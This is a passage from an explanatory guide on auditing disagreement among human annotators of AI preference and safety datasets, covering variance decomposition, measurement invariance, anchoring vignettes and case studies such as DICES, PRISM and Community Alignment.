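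Hung also ran simulated data with no format effect through the same analysis. In 5% of those simulations, the share that seemed to depend on format was above 36.5%. Collectors should run the same check, because small studies can produce large estimates by chance. Small studies can also produce negative estimates. According to Shavelson and Webb, researchers often replace these with zero, which biases the results. With only two instruments, reporting the gap between them is safer than estimating how much instruments vary in general.

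### Stable differences may not be values

Not all of the 180 stable points in the example reflect differences in values. The person component of 60 could come from people who see the same amount of harm but use the scale differently. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated on a five-point scale how well emojis chosen by eight AI models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Of the variance not due to differences between the AI models, 29.1% came from differences between annotators and another 22.9% from annotators' reactions to particular sentences.

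One annotator's average rating of 4.35 could mean that they liked the emojis more or simply gave high scores. Scale use doesn't easily explain why one person's ratings rose by 0.33 points for each additional emoji and another's by 0.09, while the third person's showed no significant relationship. That looks more like a difference in taste, although all three people used the same instrument and might have understood "captured the emotion" differently. Removing one annotator changed which AI model ranked first in two of three cases. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 annotators, and that with three, no number of sentences would be enough.

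Some statistical models separate an annotator's strictness from the content being rated. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) describes one that estimates each comment's hatefulness, each question's difficulty and each annotator's severity, or strictness. The severity estimates had a reliability of 94%, so annotators differed consistently in how strict they were. But an annotator may be strict because they favor high scores or because they believe that more speech is hateful, and subtracting severity removes the effects of both.

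Comparisons of two answers avoid the problem of strictness, but the meaning of the person term then depends on how the collector codes the choices. The term reflects differences in people's taste for length if the label records whether the longer answer won, or in their tendency to pick the left answer if it records whether that answer won. Because these labels are yes-or-no, the collector would fit the model on the log-odds scale, as Chew and colleagues did.

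The person-by-item component, 120 in the example, is a better indicator of differences in values, but it also includes stable differences in knowledge. An annotator who knows that mixing two household chemicals produces a toxic gas will rate an answer that combines them as more harmful than an annotator who doesn't know this, every time and under any wording of the instructions.

### Why a tiny component can still bias an average

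In an experiment by Kern and colleagues, annotators labeled tweets under five randomly assigned screen layouts, and the results seem to suggest that layout hardly matters. The share of "yes" labels had a standard deviation across layouts of 3.31 percentage points for offensive language and 2.70 for hate speech. Individual yes-or-no labels vary far more. Their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall share of "yes" labels, which gives 49.6 points for offensive language and 45.8 for hate speech. Layout therefore explains only 0.45% of the variance in individual offensive-language labels (3.31² / 49.6²) and 0.35% for hate speech. Even these figures include some chance variation.

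Yet layout had a large effect on the average. Each layout had about 9,000 labels, so most individual variation canceled out. If annotators account for 3% of the variance, as an earlier experiment by the same group suggested, the standard error of each layout's rate is about 0.8 points. The rates for offensive language varied across layouts by about four times that much. More labels wouldn't have reduced the effect of the layout. With about 220 independent labels, layout and chance contribute equally to the error in the average, and beyond that layout contributes more.

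The average effect of layout explains little of why two annotators disagree about a tweet, but it matters when reporting what share of tweets people find offensive. Five layouts are too few to show how much that share varies across layouts in general. If these five were a random sample of reasonable layouts, the 95% interval for the standard deviation across layouts in the share of tweets labeled offensive would be 2.0 to 9.5 percentage points. At the upper end, layout would explain 3.7% of the variance in individual labels.

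The 0.45% covers only shifts in the overall rate. It would be zero if a layout made half of the annotators stricter and the other half more lenient by the same amount, or if it raised the rate for slurs and lowered it equally for sarcasm. Kern and colleagues' annotators each used one layout, so we can't tell how any of them would have labeled under another. But Reiter and colleagues had the same AI models label the tweets under every design. Giving a model six tweets at a time instead of one raised the rate of hate speech labels by 1.8 points on average. For individual models, the effect ranged from −4.2 to +11.0 points.

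Because "helpful" is ambiguous, a new instruction can also change how every annotator interprets it without changing the average. Suppose half of the annotators take it to mean informative and half take it to mean supportive, and the new instruction makes each group switch to the other meaning. The more informative answer still wins as often as before.

### Comparing groups

A collector often wants to compare groups, such as annotators from two countries. That comparison depends on measurement invariance, which a simple model of a rating makes more precise:

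rating = starting point + slope × perceived harm + error

Suppose people in both countries perceive a harm of 50. If people in the first country report what they perceive and those in the second add 10, the averages differ by 10 points. The slope, which is how much a rating rises with each point of perceived harm, can also differ. If people in the second country report 25 plus half of what they perceive, both groups give a 50 to an answer with a perceived harm of 50, but they give 90 and 70 to one with a perceived harm of 90. To compare group averages, researchers need equal starting points and equal slopes.

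Statisticians can test whether groups use a rating scale the same way if people answer several related questions about each item. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports such tests on hate speech ratings, comparing older with younger annotators and people with high and low scores on five personality traits. The ratings failed the test for strict invariance, which normally requires groups to have equal intercepts, slopes and amounts of error. Ratings can fail this test just because one group answers less consistently than another. The paper acknowledges that the result doesn't directly show how people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

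*Differential item functioning* is a failure of invariance on one question. To detect it, researchers match people from different groups who gave similar answers to the other questions, then compare their answers to the suspect question. Suppose annotators in two countries answer ten yes-or-no questions about whether an AI response is insulting, frightening, disrespectful and so on. Suppose also that, among people who said yes to four of the other nine questions, 60% in one country and 35% in the other call the response disrespectful. That gap suggests that the question works differently in the two countries, perhaps because of the translation or because their norms of respect differ.

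The method assumes that most of the other questions work the same way in both groups. If people in one country say yes more readily to all ten questions, researchers will match them with people in the other country who perceive more harm, and no single question will stand out.

*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) gives a related example from 44,813 ratings of comments about people of color. White annotators gave slightly higher hate speech scores on average. The text features that predicted high scores also differed significantly between white annotators and annotators of color, although the reported test implies that this difference explained only about 2% of the remaining variance. Annotators of color were more sensitive to context-dependent material, including Spanish-language conflicts within a community. Some of them may have understood comments that other annotators couldn't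 read, so the difference may partly reflect language skills rather than values.

### Anchoring vignettes

If people use a rating scale differently, data collectors can measure how each person uses it. King and colleagues introduced *anchoring vignettes* in 2004 for survey questions that people in different countries interpreted differently. In one application, respondents in China reported having more say in government than respondents in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections. Respondents also read short descriptions of fictional people with varying political influence and rated how much say each one had. When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of the fictional people, the order of the two countries reversed.

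For harm ratings, the vignettes could describe three users who follow an AI model's advice. One feels sick for a day, one spends a night in the hospital, and one permanently loses their sight. Each annotator rates these cases along with the answer the collector wants to study.

| | Sick for a day | Night in the hospital | Loss of sight | Answer under study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 20 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
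| Ben | 40 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Chloe | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 |

Ana and Ben both place the answer between a night in the hospital and loss of sight, although their scores differ by 20 points. Chloe's score is only 10 points from Ben's, but she considers the answer worse than loss of sight. The raw scores therefore make Ana and Ben look further apart than Ben and Chloe, even though Ben and Chloe disagree more about how bad the answer is.

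The method depends on two assumptions. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives the same level of harm in any given vignette, apart from random variation. *Response consistency* means that each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the answers under study.

These assumptions are hard to satisfy together when ratings depend on values. If a vignette describes an AI model telling a racist joke, people may rate it differently because they disagree about how harmful the joke is. Equivalence then fails, and using the vignette as an anchor would subtract the difference the collector wants to measure. Physical injuries are safer anchors because people are more likely to agree on their severity. But an annotator who uses the whole scale for injuries may use only the lower half for insults, and response consistency then fails. A collector can use several sets of vignettes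 and check whether the corrected results agree, though all the sets could fail in the same way.

### When values determine what "harmful" means

Annotators' values sometimes determine how they interpret the instructions, although we have so far treated values and interpretation as separate causes. Suppose a user asks an AI model for a joke mocking a religious figure, and the model writes one. Two annotators read the instructions carefully and rate how harmful the joke is. One counts only damage to people's health, safety or finances as harm, and rates it 10. The other believes that mocking the sacred is itself a harm, and rates it 80.

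If the collector changes the question to "How likely is this answer to cause physical or financial injury?", both annotators answer 10. The variance model now classifies the original disagreement as instrument-by-person variance. The annotators' moral beliefs led them to understand "harmful" differently, so this classification alone doesn't make the disagreement an artifact. The definition of a genuine value difference doesn't settle the case either. It requires the difference to persist under other *reasonable* instruments, and the second annotator could object that the narrower question leaves out the harm that matters.

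Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish differences in interpretation, which call for a better instrument, from differences in values, for which a personalized model may be appropriate. They also note that people's values affect how they weigh the tradeoffs within abstract concepts such as helpfulness. The two annotators' disagreement about the joke fits both descriptions. Chew and colleagues' model can't separate interpretation from values either, because it has a single term for an annotator's own view of an item.

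A collector can make progress by asking narrower questions about the same answer. Does the joke mock a religious figure? Could it lead to physical or financial injury? Should an AI model write it for a user who asks? If the two annotators agree on the first two questions but still disagree on the third after the collector rewords it several times, they disagree about what the model should do, whatever each means by "harmful". If they agree on the third as well, the gap of 70 points came mostly from how they use the word. The third question is also ambiguous, because "should" could refer to good manners, company policy or morality, so the collector still needs to interview the annotators to find out what they meant.

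Differences in what annotators know can complicate such a case further. *Activating the Annotator* uses posts that look like ordinary policy concerns or cultural commentary to most readers but borrow their framing from exclusionary communities. An annotator who recognizes the framing may see a threat where another sees an opinion about immigration, even if both would condemn the threat equally. The collector could explain the reference and ask both to rate the post again. If their ratings converge, they probably disagreed because only one of them knew the reference, although the explanation may also have persuaded someone. If the ratings stay apart, a difference in values becomes more likely.

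Such an explanation would not make the two annotators agree about the religious joke, because both already understand it. If the collector keeps the question about physical and financial injury, their labels will agree, and a reward model trained on those labels will learn that the joke is nearly harmless. The second annotator will object to the joke as strongly as before, but the data will not record the objection.

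## Auditing datasets that were collected without an experiment

Most people who use preference data did not collect it and can't ask the annotators to redo the labels under different instructions. Public datasets usually have one instrument and few labels per item. According to a comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), only one person judged each prompt in the Anthropic data, and the release doesn't identify annotators. Nobody can therefore check whether two labels came from the same person. An audit of such data can't estimate the terms that need a crossed design, but it can rule out some causes of disagreement and identify others worth testing in a new experiment.

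### Checking the instructions and the batches

An audit can best start with the instructions. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean et al., 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found goals as vague as reducing "immoral" text. Most projects that compared answers did not let annotators reject all of them.

An auditor can turn each gap in the instructions into a prediction. For example, if the instructions don't mention refusals, annotators should disagree more often about pairs in which one answer refuses than about other pairs. If disagreement is no higher on those pairs, the gap probably did little harm. If it is higher, the gap is one possible cause, but annotators may also differ over what a model should refuse.

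Instructions can also change what people talk about. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines about what makes a response good, but they asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about personal values and two about something controversial. The requests for controversy brought more conversations about abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, while the open requests brought more about recipes and travel. The amount of contested material in PRISM therefore depends partly on how many controversial conversations the researchers requested.

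If a dataset has dates and annotator IDs, an auditor can also look for sudden shifts between batches. Suppose the longer answer wins 62% of comparisons in March and 54% in April. The auditor recalculates both percentages within each type of request, in case April had more coding questions, and then only among annotators who worked in both months. If the drop remains, neither the mix of requests nor staff turnover explains it. New instructions could, but so could corrections from a supervisor or a new model writing the answers.

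### Sorting disagreements by cause

When several people judged each pair, an auditor can read the pairs they disagreed on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. For MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores into preferences for about 12,000 pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs because its creators removed samples with high disagreement.

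The researchers counted annotators as diverging on a pair when they favored different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The two rates are hard to compare, partly because a larger group has more chances to disagree. If each annotator independently picks the better response 90% of the time, three annotators will split on 27% of pairs and four will split on 34%. This model ignores ties and strength of preference, but it shows that occasional mistakes could produce rates in this range.

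Slips are a less convincing explanation of disagreement when some annotators strongly prefer one response and others strongly prefer the other. That happened on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

To identify causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories, grouped into four classes: underspecified requests, response style, refusals and errors. The table covers every class except refusals. The last column is an assessment of what better instructions could do, which the study did not test.

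| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Could instructions settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecified request | Asked to "pretend" to be a database server, one response describes the server and the other acts like one | 20% | 22% | Often, by saying how to treat a request with two readings |
| Style: length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% | They can fix the label, but tastes would still differ |
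| Style: format | Lists or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% | They can fix the label, but tastes would still differ |
| Style: complexity | How technical to make an explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% | Often, by describing the intended reader |
| Style: aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% | No, except by imposing one taste |
| Errors | A flawed answer about an algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% | Partly, by saying how much errors matter; annotators also need the skill to find them |

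One pair can have several causes, so the shares overlap.

Refusals can involve either values or facts. In one pair, a user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response rejects the idea while the other lists some ways. The developer can write a policy for such requests and annotators can apply it, but the annotators may still disagree about hitting animals. In another pair, one response says it can't evaluate "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" and the other attempts an interpretation. For this pair, the developer could state in the instructions what the model can do.

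Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they named the same causes. Counting only identical sets of causes as agreement, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. By convention, an alpha of at least 0.67 allows tentative conclusions, a threshold that MultiPref barely meets and HelpSteer2 misses. The coding is reliable enough to show that style comes up often, but not to rank the causes finely.

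Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. The coding alone can't establish this, because the coders inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the annotators. If one response has 356 words and the other 53, length will look like a plausible cause whatever the annotators were thinking. Mixing in pairs on which everyone agreed, without telling the coders which ones they are, would be a useful control. If length differs noticeably in 38% of the divided pairs and in 35% of the unanimous ones, length explains little of the disagreement.

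Models trained to predict which pairs of responses would divide people provide better evidence that the disagreement isn't all carelessness. Given one strongly divided pair and one other pair, the best models ranked the divided pair as more divisive about 62% of the time for MultiPref and 65% for HelpSteer2, where guessing would give 50%. Careless clicking unrelated to the responses would not be predictable. But this doesn't show that the disagreement comes from differences in taste, because a model can just as easily learn to recognize requests that the instructions fail to cover.

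### When preferences reverse between datasets

Some features of a response help it win in one dataset and hurt it in another. Movva and colleagues took 10,000 random pairs of responses from each dataset, had a language model mark which response in each pair showed more of a feature, and controlled for length. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in the Anthropic data. LMArena users strongly favored an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked informality more than any other feature in the comparison. A critical stance that emphasized harms helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment.

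The Reddit and Anthropic datasets differ in at least four ways, any of which could reverse the preference for humor. The reversal doesn't by itself show that Reddit users value humor and Anthropic's crowdworkers don't.

| What differs | Why jokes might win on Reddit and lose in the Anthropic data | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Reddit voters may enjoy jokes more than paid crowdworkers do | Have both groups judge the same pairs |
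| Prompts | Reddit may have more lighthearted questions | Compare only similar prompts |
| Response writers | People wrote the Reddit replies, and an early chatbot's jokes may have been worse | Show the same people jokes from both sources |
| Instructions | Crowdworkers had to look for helpful or harmful responses, while Reddit voters had no such task | Give both groups the same question |

An auditor can compare similar prompts using existing data. The other tests usually require new labels.

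Even within one dataset, a feature's effect on win rate can be misleading. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The annotators, 75% of whom described themselves as center or left-leaning, may care about the environment and still not want to read about it in reply to an unrelated question.

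Comparisons on shared items are more informative, because the prompts and responses stay the same. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides one for safety. In DICES-350, the smaller of its two datasets, a large and varied group of American raters and a group of safety experts judged the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. The experts' label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%.

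That pattern rules out different prompts and models as causes, but other explanations are still possible. The experts came from the group that writes the rating guidelines, so they knew the rules better than the raters did. They may also have been more cautious. Part of the gap could come from the majority rule, since a conversation that 45% of raters consider unsafe gets the label "safe". An auditor can check this by replacing the majority label with the percentage of raters who said unsafe. If most of the disputed conversations are close to 50%, then 34% overstates the difference between the experts and the raters.

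### Evidence for differences between groups

Ratings also differ between groups of people within a dataset. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models overall and then separately by region. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, LLaMA 7B fell seven places in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. These are the largest moves within each region, and the researchers also found that samples of 100 people produce noisy rankings. An auditor should draw many random groups of participants, each the size of the African group, and count how often some model moves seven places by chance. Topics also matter, since participants' backgrounds predicted some of what they chose to discuss.

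PRISM's opening survey provides stronger evidence of individual differences. Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about whether it should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Everyone answered the same questions, so different instructions can't explain why opinions varied so much more on values. However, participants' survey answers correlated only weakly with their ratings of the same qualities in conversation. A group difference would be more convincing if it appeared in both the survey and the conversations.

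The researchers also found that no model won a majority. In the American sample, even the most popular one had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among four models. This could happen even if everyone had the same taste, as long as each model's responses varied in quality. Under the usual formula for choices, a model that beats each of three equal rivals 71% of the time will win 45% of four-way contests. Better evidence of different tastes is that people still rated responses differently when they had asked nearly the same thing. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists included seven religious and seven nonreligious participants. Some of that variation may come from the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found within individual PRISM participants.

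For the Community Alignment project, YouGov surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Researchers had selected two of the four to express opposing values, such as faith in traditional religion and secular reasoning, and a third to express a balance between them. In all five countries, substantial numbers of people leaned toward each combination of values. People within a country took the same survey, so differences between surveys can't explain the variation among them. With this much variation, nationality would be a poor guide to any one person's choices.

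Chance probably accounts for some of the spread in people's averages. If the prompts were divided evenly, each person answered about seven on the contrast between traditional and secular values. If the traditional response counts as 0, the balanced one as 0.5 and the secular one as 1, a quarter of people choosing at random would average below 0.3 or above 0.7. To see how much of the spread is stable, the researchers could correlate each person's choices on half of the prompts with their choices on the other half.

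The same project shows that ordinary preference datasets can also understate how much people differ. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, included a response with traditional values. Asking a model for four responses with "diverse values" raised this to 60%. Low disagreement in a conventional dataset therefore doesn't show that people share the same values. The Community Alignment team used the second method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. At least ten annotators judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

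In the DICES data, groups can differ widely on individual conversations. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will wait. Of 25 White raters, 36% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their point, and if all 350 conversations divided raters about evenly and race had no effect, about seven would still show a gap this large by chance. But the history of racist violence is a good reason to expect a gap on this particular conversation, so chance is a weaker explanation here than it would be for an arbitrary conversation.

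Statistical models of ratings from 252 people in the United States and India showed strong combined effects of race and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. They also showed that Indigenous raters were especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, although that group had only ten people. The models pooled three phases of data collection. The first two recruited in both countries, while the third recruited only in the United States and used different conversations. Many of the South Asian raters were probably in India, so an effect of ethnicity could partly reflect the country or the phase.

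### Why weak demographic effects don't rule out differing values

Demographics often explain little of the variation in labels. Xu and Jurgens report that demographics don't consistently explain disagreement on less social tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, and that adding them to a model may improve its predictions only slightly. In judgments of offensiveness, people's moral values mattered more than where they lived.

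Even a large gap between groups can account for a small share of the variance in labels. In the lynching conversation, 16 of the 23 Black raters and 9 of the 25 White raters called the conversation unsafe. That gap of 34 percentage points accounts for only 11% of the variance in whether raters called it unsafe. The rest is variation within the two groups, so knowing a rater's race still leaves a lot of uncertainty about their label.

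The remaining variation may reflect real preferences rather than noise. Imagine two countries where everyone has a firm preference between religious and secular advice. In one country 55% prefer religious advice, and in the other 45% do. Country explains only 1% of the variance in their choices, even though every choice reflects a lasting personal preference. A developer who looked only at country averages would conclude that there was almost no difference in preferences to accommodate. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the *ecological fallacy*.

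Repeated choices by the same person give more direct evidence. In Community Alignment, the median annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to look for personal patterns. Most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% had the opposite preference, assuming that preferences follow a bell curve. They also estimated each person's preference for lists from up to 16 conversations and used it to predict that person's choices in other conversations. Predictions improved by up to 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain. Some differences between annotators therefore persisted across conversations under the same instructions. The difference over lists was most likely a matter of taste, which a developer may want to accommodate even though it has little to do with moral values.

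### A short audit of DICES-350

DICES-350 is unusually suitable for an audit because 123 people rated all 350 conversations and the release includes their answers to individual questions. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor quality, which left 36,400 overall ratings, of which about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The question for an audit is whether this disagreement shows that people have different values about safety.

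Raters answered 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations such as promoting a brand. The researchers counted a conversation as unsafe if a rater said yes to any of them, so the overall label isn't the rater's own verdict. This rule can magnify small differences in how readily people say yes. If the answers are independent, a rater with a 1% chance of saying yes to each question will have 15% of their conversations counted as unsafe, while one with a 4% chance will have 48%. Two raters with the same overall label may also have objected to different things, so an auditor should start with the answers to the individual questions.

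The larger dataset, DICES-990, needs separate treatment because its raters answered 24 questions, which gave them more chances to say yes. An auditor who pooled the datasets could mistake the effect of the extra questions for a difference between people. One advantage of DICES-990 is that two mostly different groups of 96 raters judged its 990 conversations in separate phases. If raters from the same country gave the same conversations very different labels in the two phases, something other than nationality must be involved.

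The auditor should also repeat the analysis with the 19 excluded raters restored. Many had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which is good reason to doubt their ratings. But Homan and colleagues say that raters could also come under review for disagreeing unusually often with others, and a careful person with rare views might disagree just as often. If a group difference appears in only one of the two analyses, it is too fragile to rely on.

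To sort the disagreements by cause, two people who haven't seen the ratings can code the 50 most divided conversations and 50 on which nearly everyone agreed. They might record whether the chatbot understood the user, whether the topic requires special knowledge, and which of the 16 questions could plausibly apply. Raters also reported whether each conversation was comprehensible and whether its topic was familiar, so the auditor can check whether disagreement shrinks among raters who understood the conversation.

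Comparisons between groups should cover several questions and topics. Suppose Black raters say yes more often than White raters to the questions about bias, mainly in the 22% of conversations about race. That would fit a difference in how the groups perceive racial harm. If they instead said yes more often to every question, including the one about promoting brands, a general readiness to say yes would be a simpler explanation. The auditor can look for such patterns in half of the conversations and test them on the other half, which guards against mistaking chance gaps for real ones.

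This audit could establish that some raters are consistently stricter than others, and that certain groups differ on certain subjects. It couldn't show whether the differences would appear with different questions, because every rater used the same 16. It also couldn't separate a person's lasting view of a particular conversation from a passing reaction without repeated ratings. The results wouldn't represent Americans in general, and they wouldn't represent ordinary chatbot use because the people in these conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

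A rater who marked the lynching conversation safe may have missed the reference, decided that the chatbot missed it and meant no harm, or thought that none of the 16 questions covered it. The dataset gives all these raters the same label as someone who saw the danger and considered it acceptable.

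## Deciding what to do with each kind of disagreement

If a rater marked the lynching conversation safe because they missed the reference, they need it explained. If they thought none of the 16 questions covered it, the questionnaire needs improving. If they saw the danger and considered it acceptable, their label is worth keeping.

Two frameworks match causes of disagreement to remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers by how much they reveal about a person's preferences. *Data Annotation as Measurement* sorts problems by where they arise, drawing on 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation teams.

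| What went wrong, if anything | Ghafouri and colleagues | *Data Annotation as Measurement* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The annotator ignored or misapplied clear instructions | Fix the instrument or screen annotators | Error: retrain, give feedback or filter annotators |
| The instructions allow several readings | Fix the instrument | Ambiguity: improve the instructions or categories |
| The item lacks the information needed to judge it | No rule | Impossibility: reprocess or remove the item |
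| The annotator has no preference | Exclude or downweight the answer | No separate category |
| The annotator formed a preference while answering | Improve the question; interpret with caution | No separate category |
| People hold different values | Train on the answers, using methods that represent several views | Subjectivity: improve the instructions or categories |
| The label came from outside the intended population | No rule | Identity: filter annotators |

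The last row covers cases such as a language model answering a question about human preferences.

The frameworks disagree about how to handle differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues would preserve them, while the other framework lists the same remedy for subjectivity as for ambiguity. Rewriting helps when annotators are supposed to apply a rule, but in an opinion survey it would erase the differences the collector set out to measure.

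Pushing annotators to agree on a subjective question can produce useless labels. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how a UCLA research team worked hard to get its coders to agree on how violent television shows were. The coders agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll advise against defining concepts like violence exhaustively, while Ghafouri and colleagues recommend concrete rubrics and separate ratings for each quality. A collector can do both by asking the narrow questions and then asking for an overall judgment in the annotator's own terms.

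*Data Annotation as Measurement* recommends repeating items to distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity. Repeats can separate stable answers from random ones, but they can't reveal a consistent misreading. The paper also suggests a button for items that nobody could judge from the information given, which is a more direct way to find them. Repeats are still worth having, but they are rare. The paper cites a count of 56 papers that report them, out of more than 80,000 in a large archive of language-processing research.

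### Mistaking an instrument effect for a value

The developer in the earlier example merged labels from two guidelines, one stressing completeness and the other brevity. Suppose each annotator picks the longer answer 70% of the time under the completeness guideline and 30% under the brevity guideline. The developer knows who gave each label but not which guideline applied.

With 50 labels per person, nearly everyone falls clearly into a group that seems to like long answers or a group that seems to like short ones. Anyone who had received the other guideline would have landed in the other group. A model that learns each person's tendency will correctly predict 70% of their other choices, compared with 50% for a model that treats everyone alike, so the developer would reasonably conclude that personalization works. But the personalized model has learned how the guideline affected each person's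 labels, and the accuracy test can't detect this because each person's test labels were collected under the same guideline. If the developer tested the predictions on labels that the same people gave under the other guideline, accuracy would fall to 30%, which is worse than guessing.

This mistake is easy to make with existing methods. Xu and Jurgens found that models designed to learn from disagreement mostly represent differences between annotators and rarely represent the instructions, interface or label scheme. They suggest adding the task design to these models, which is possible only if someone recorded that design.

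### Mistaking a value for an error

Now suppose 30% of people firmly believe an AI model should refuse to write jokes mocking religious figures, and 70% firmly prefer that it write them. Five randomly chosen annotators judge each pair of answers. The table shows how three ways of handling their labels change what a reward model learns.

| Labels used for training | Share favoring refusal | Lead of the joke over the refusal |
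| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 30% | 0.85 |
| The majority label for each pair | 16% | 1.64 |
| Only pairs on which all five agree | 1.4% | 4.24 |

Requiring unanimity discards 83% of the pairs, and in those that remain, a sizable minority looks much smaller than it is. The remaining labels agree perfectly, so a quality report would show an improvement.

Removing annotators carries the same risk. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent annotators, some majority harm labels changed, but they leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. A fair test would compare a reward model trained on the filtered data with one trained after removing the same number of annotators at random.

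### How handling disagreement changed trained models

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules for handling disagreement. The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts, using five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 responses. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the toxicity ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' responses.

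| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score compared with no fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal, but the benefit may come from using more of the ratings rather than from preserving dissent. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping all the ratings, even though it also hides disagreement, since a 1 and a 5 become the same 3 as two ratings of 3. Using a single rater worked slightly worse than majority voting, even though it doesn't favor the majority view. The consensus rule had the least data because raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, leaving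 roughly 260. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents the people who disagreed.

The researchers tested shorter scales by merging the five points into three, or by dropping neutral ratings and merging the rest into two. Toxicity fell by 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. Everyone had answered on the five-point scale, so this comparison measures the effect of discarding detail after collection. People might have answered differently if they had seen fewer options.

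The way researchers combined the ratings affected the models' toxicity more than whose ratings they used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while the gap between keeping all ratings and taking the majority was 0.084. A developer who compares models trained on two groups' labels therefore has to process both sets the same way. Even then, the group difference could partly reflect differences in how women and men use the rating scale, because each participant rated only five responses and the main analysis has no check for this.

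### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice can create disagreement between two annotators who find both answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice by asking 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each prompt and accept any number of them. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts.

On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had the support of two or more people. Training toward a single winner would discard the other supported responses. For example, a model asked when Malaysia became independent could say 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

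Chua and colleagues interpret the discarded responses as reflecting different cultural and practical viewpoints. The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more responses with majority support is weak evidence for that, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, the share would still have been about 80%.

The study also reports that choosing a single winner for each prompt distorted the ranking. Response A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place. If acceptances were random and ties went to the earlier letter, A would win about 56 prompts, B 31 and C 19. Tie-breaking may therefore explain most of A's lead.

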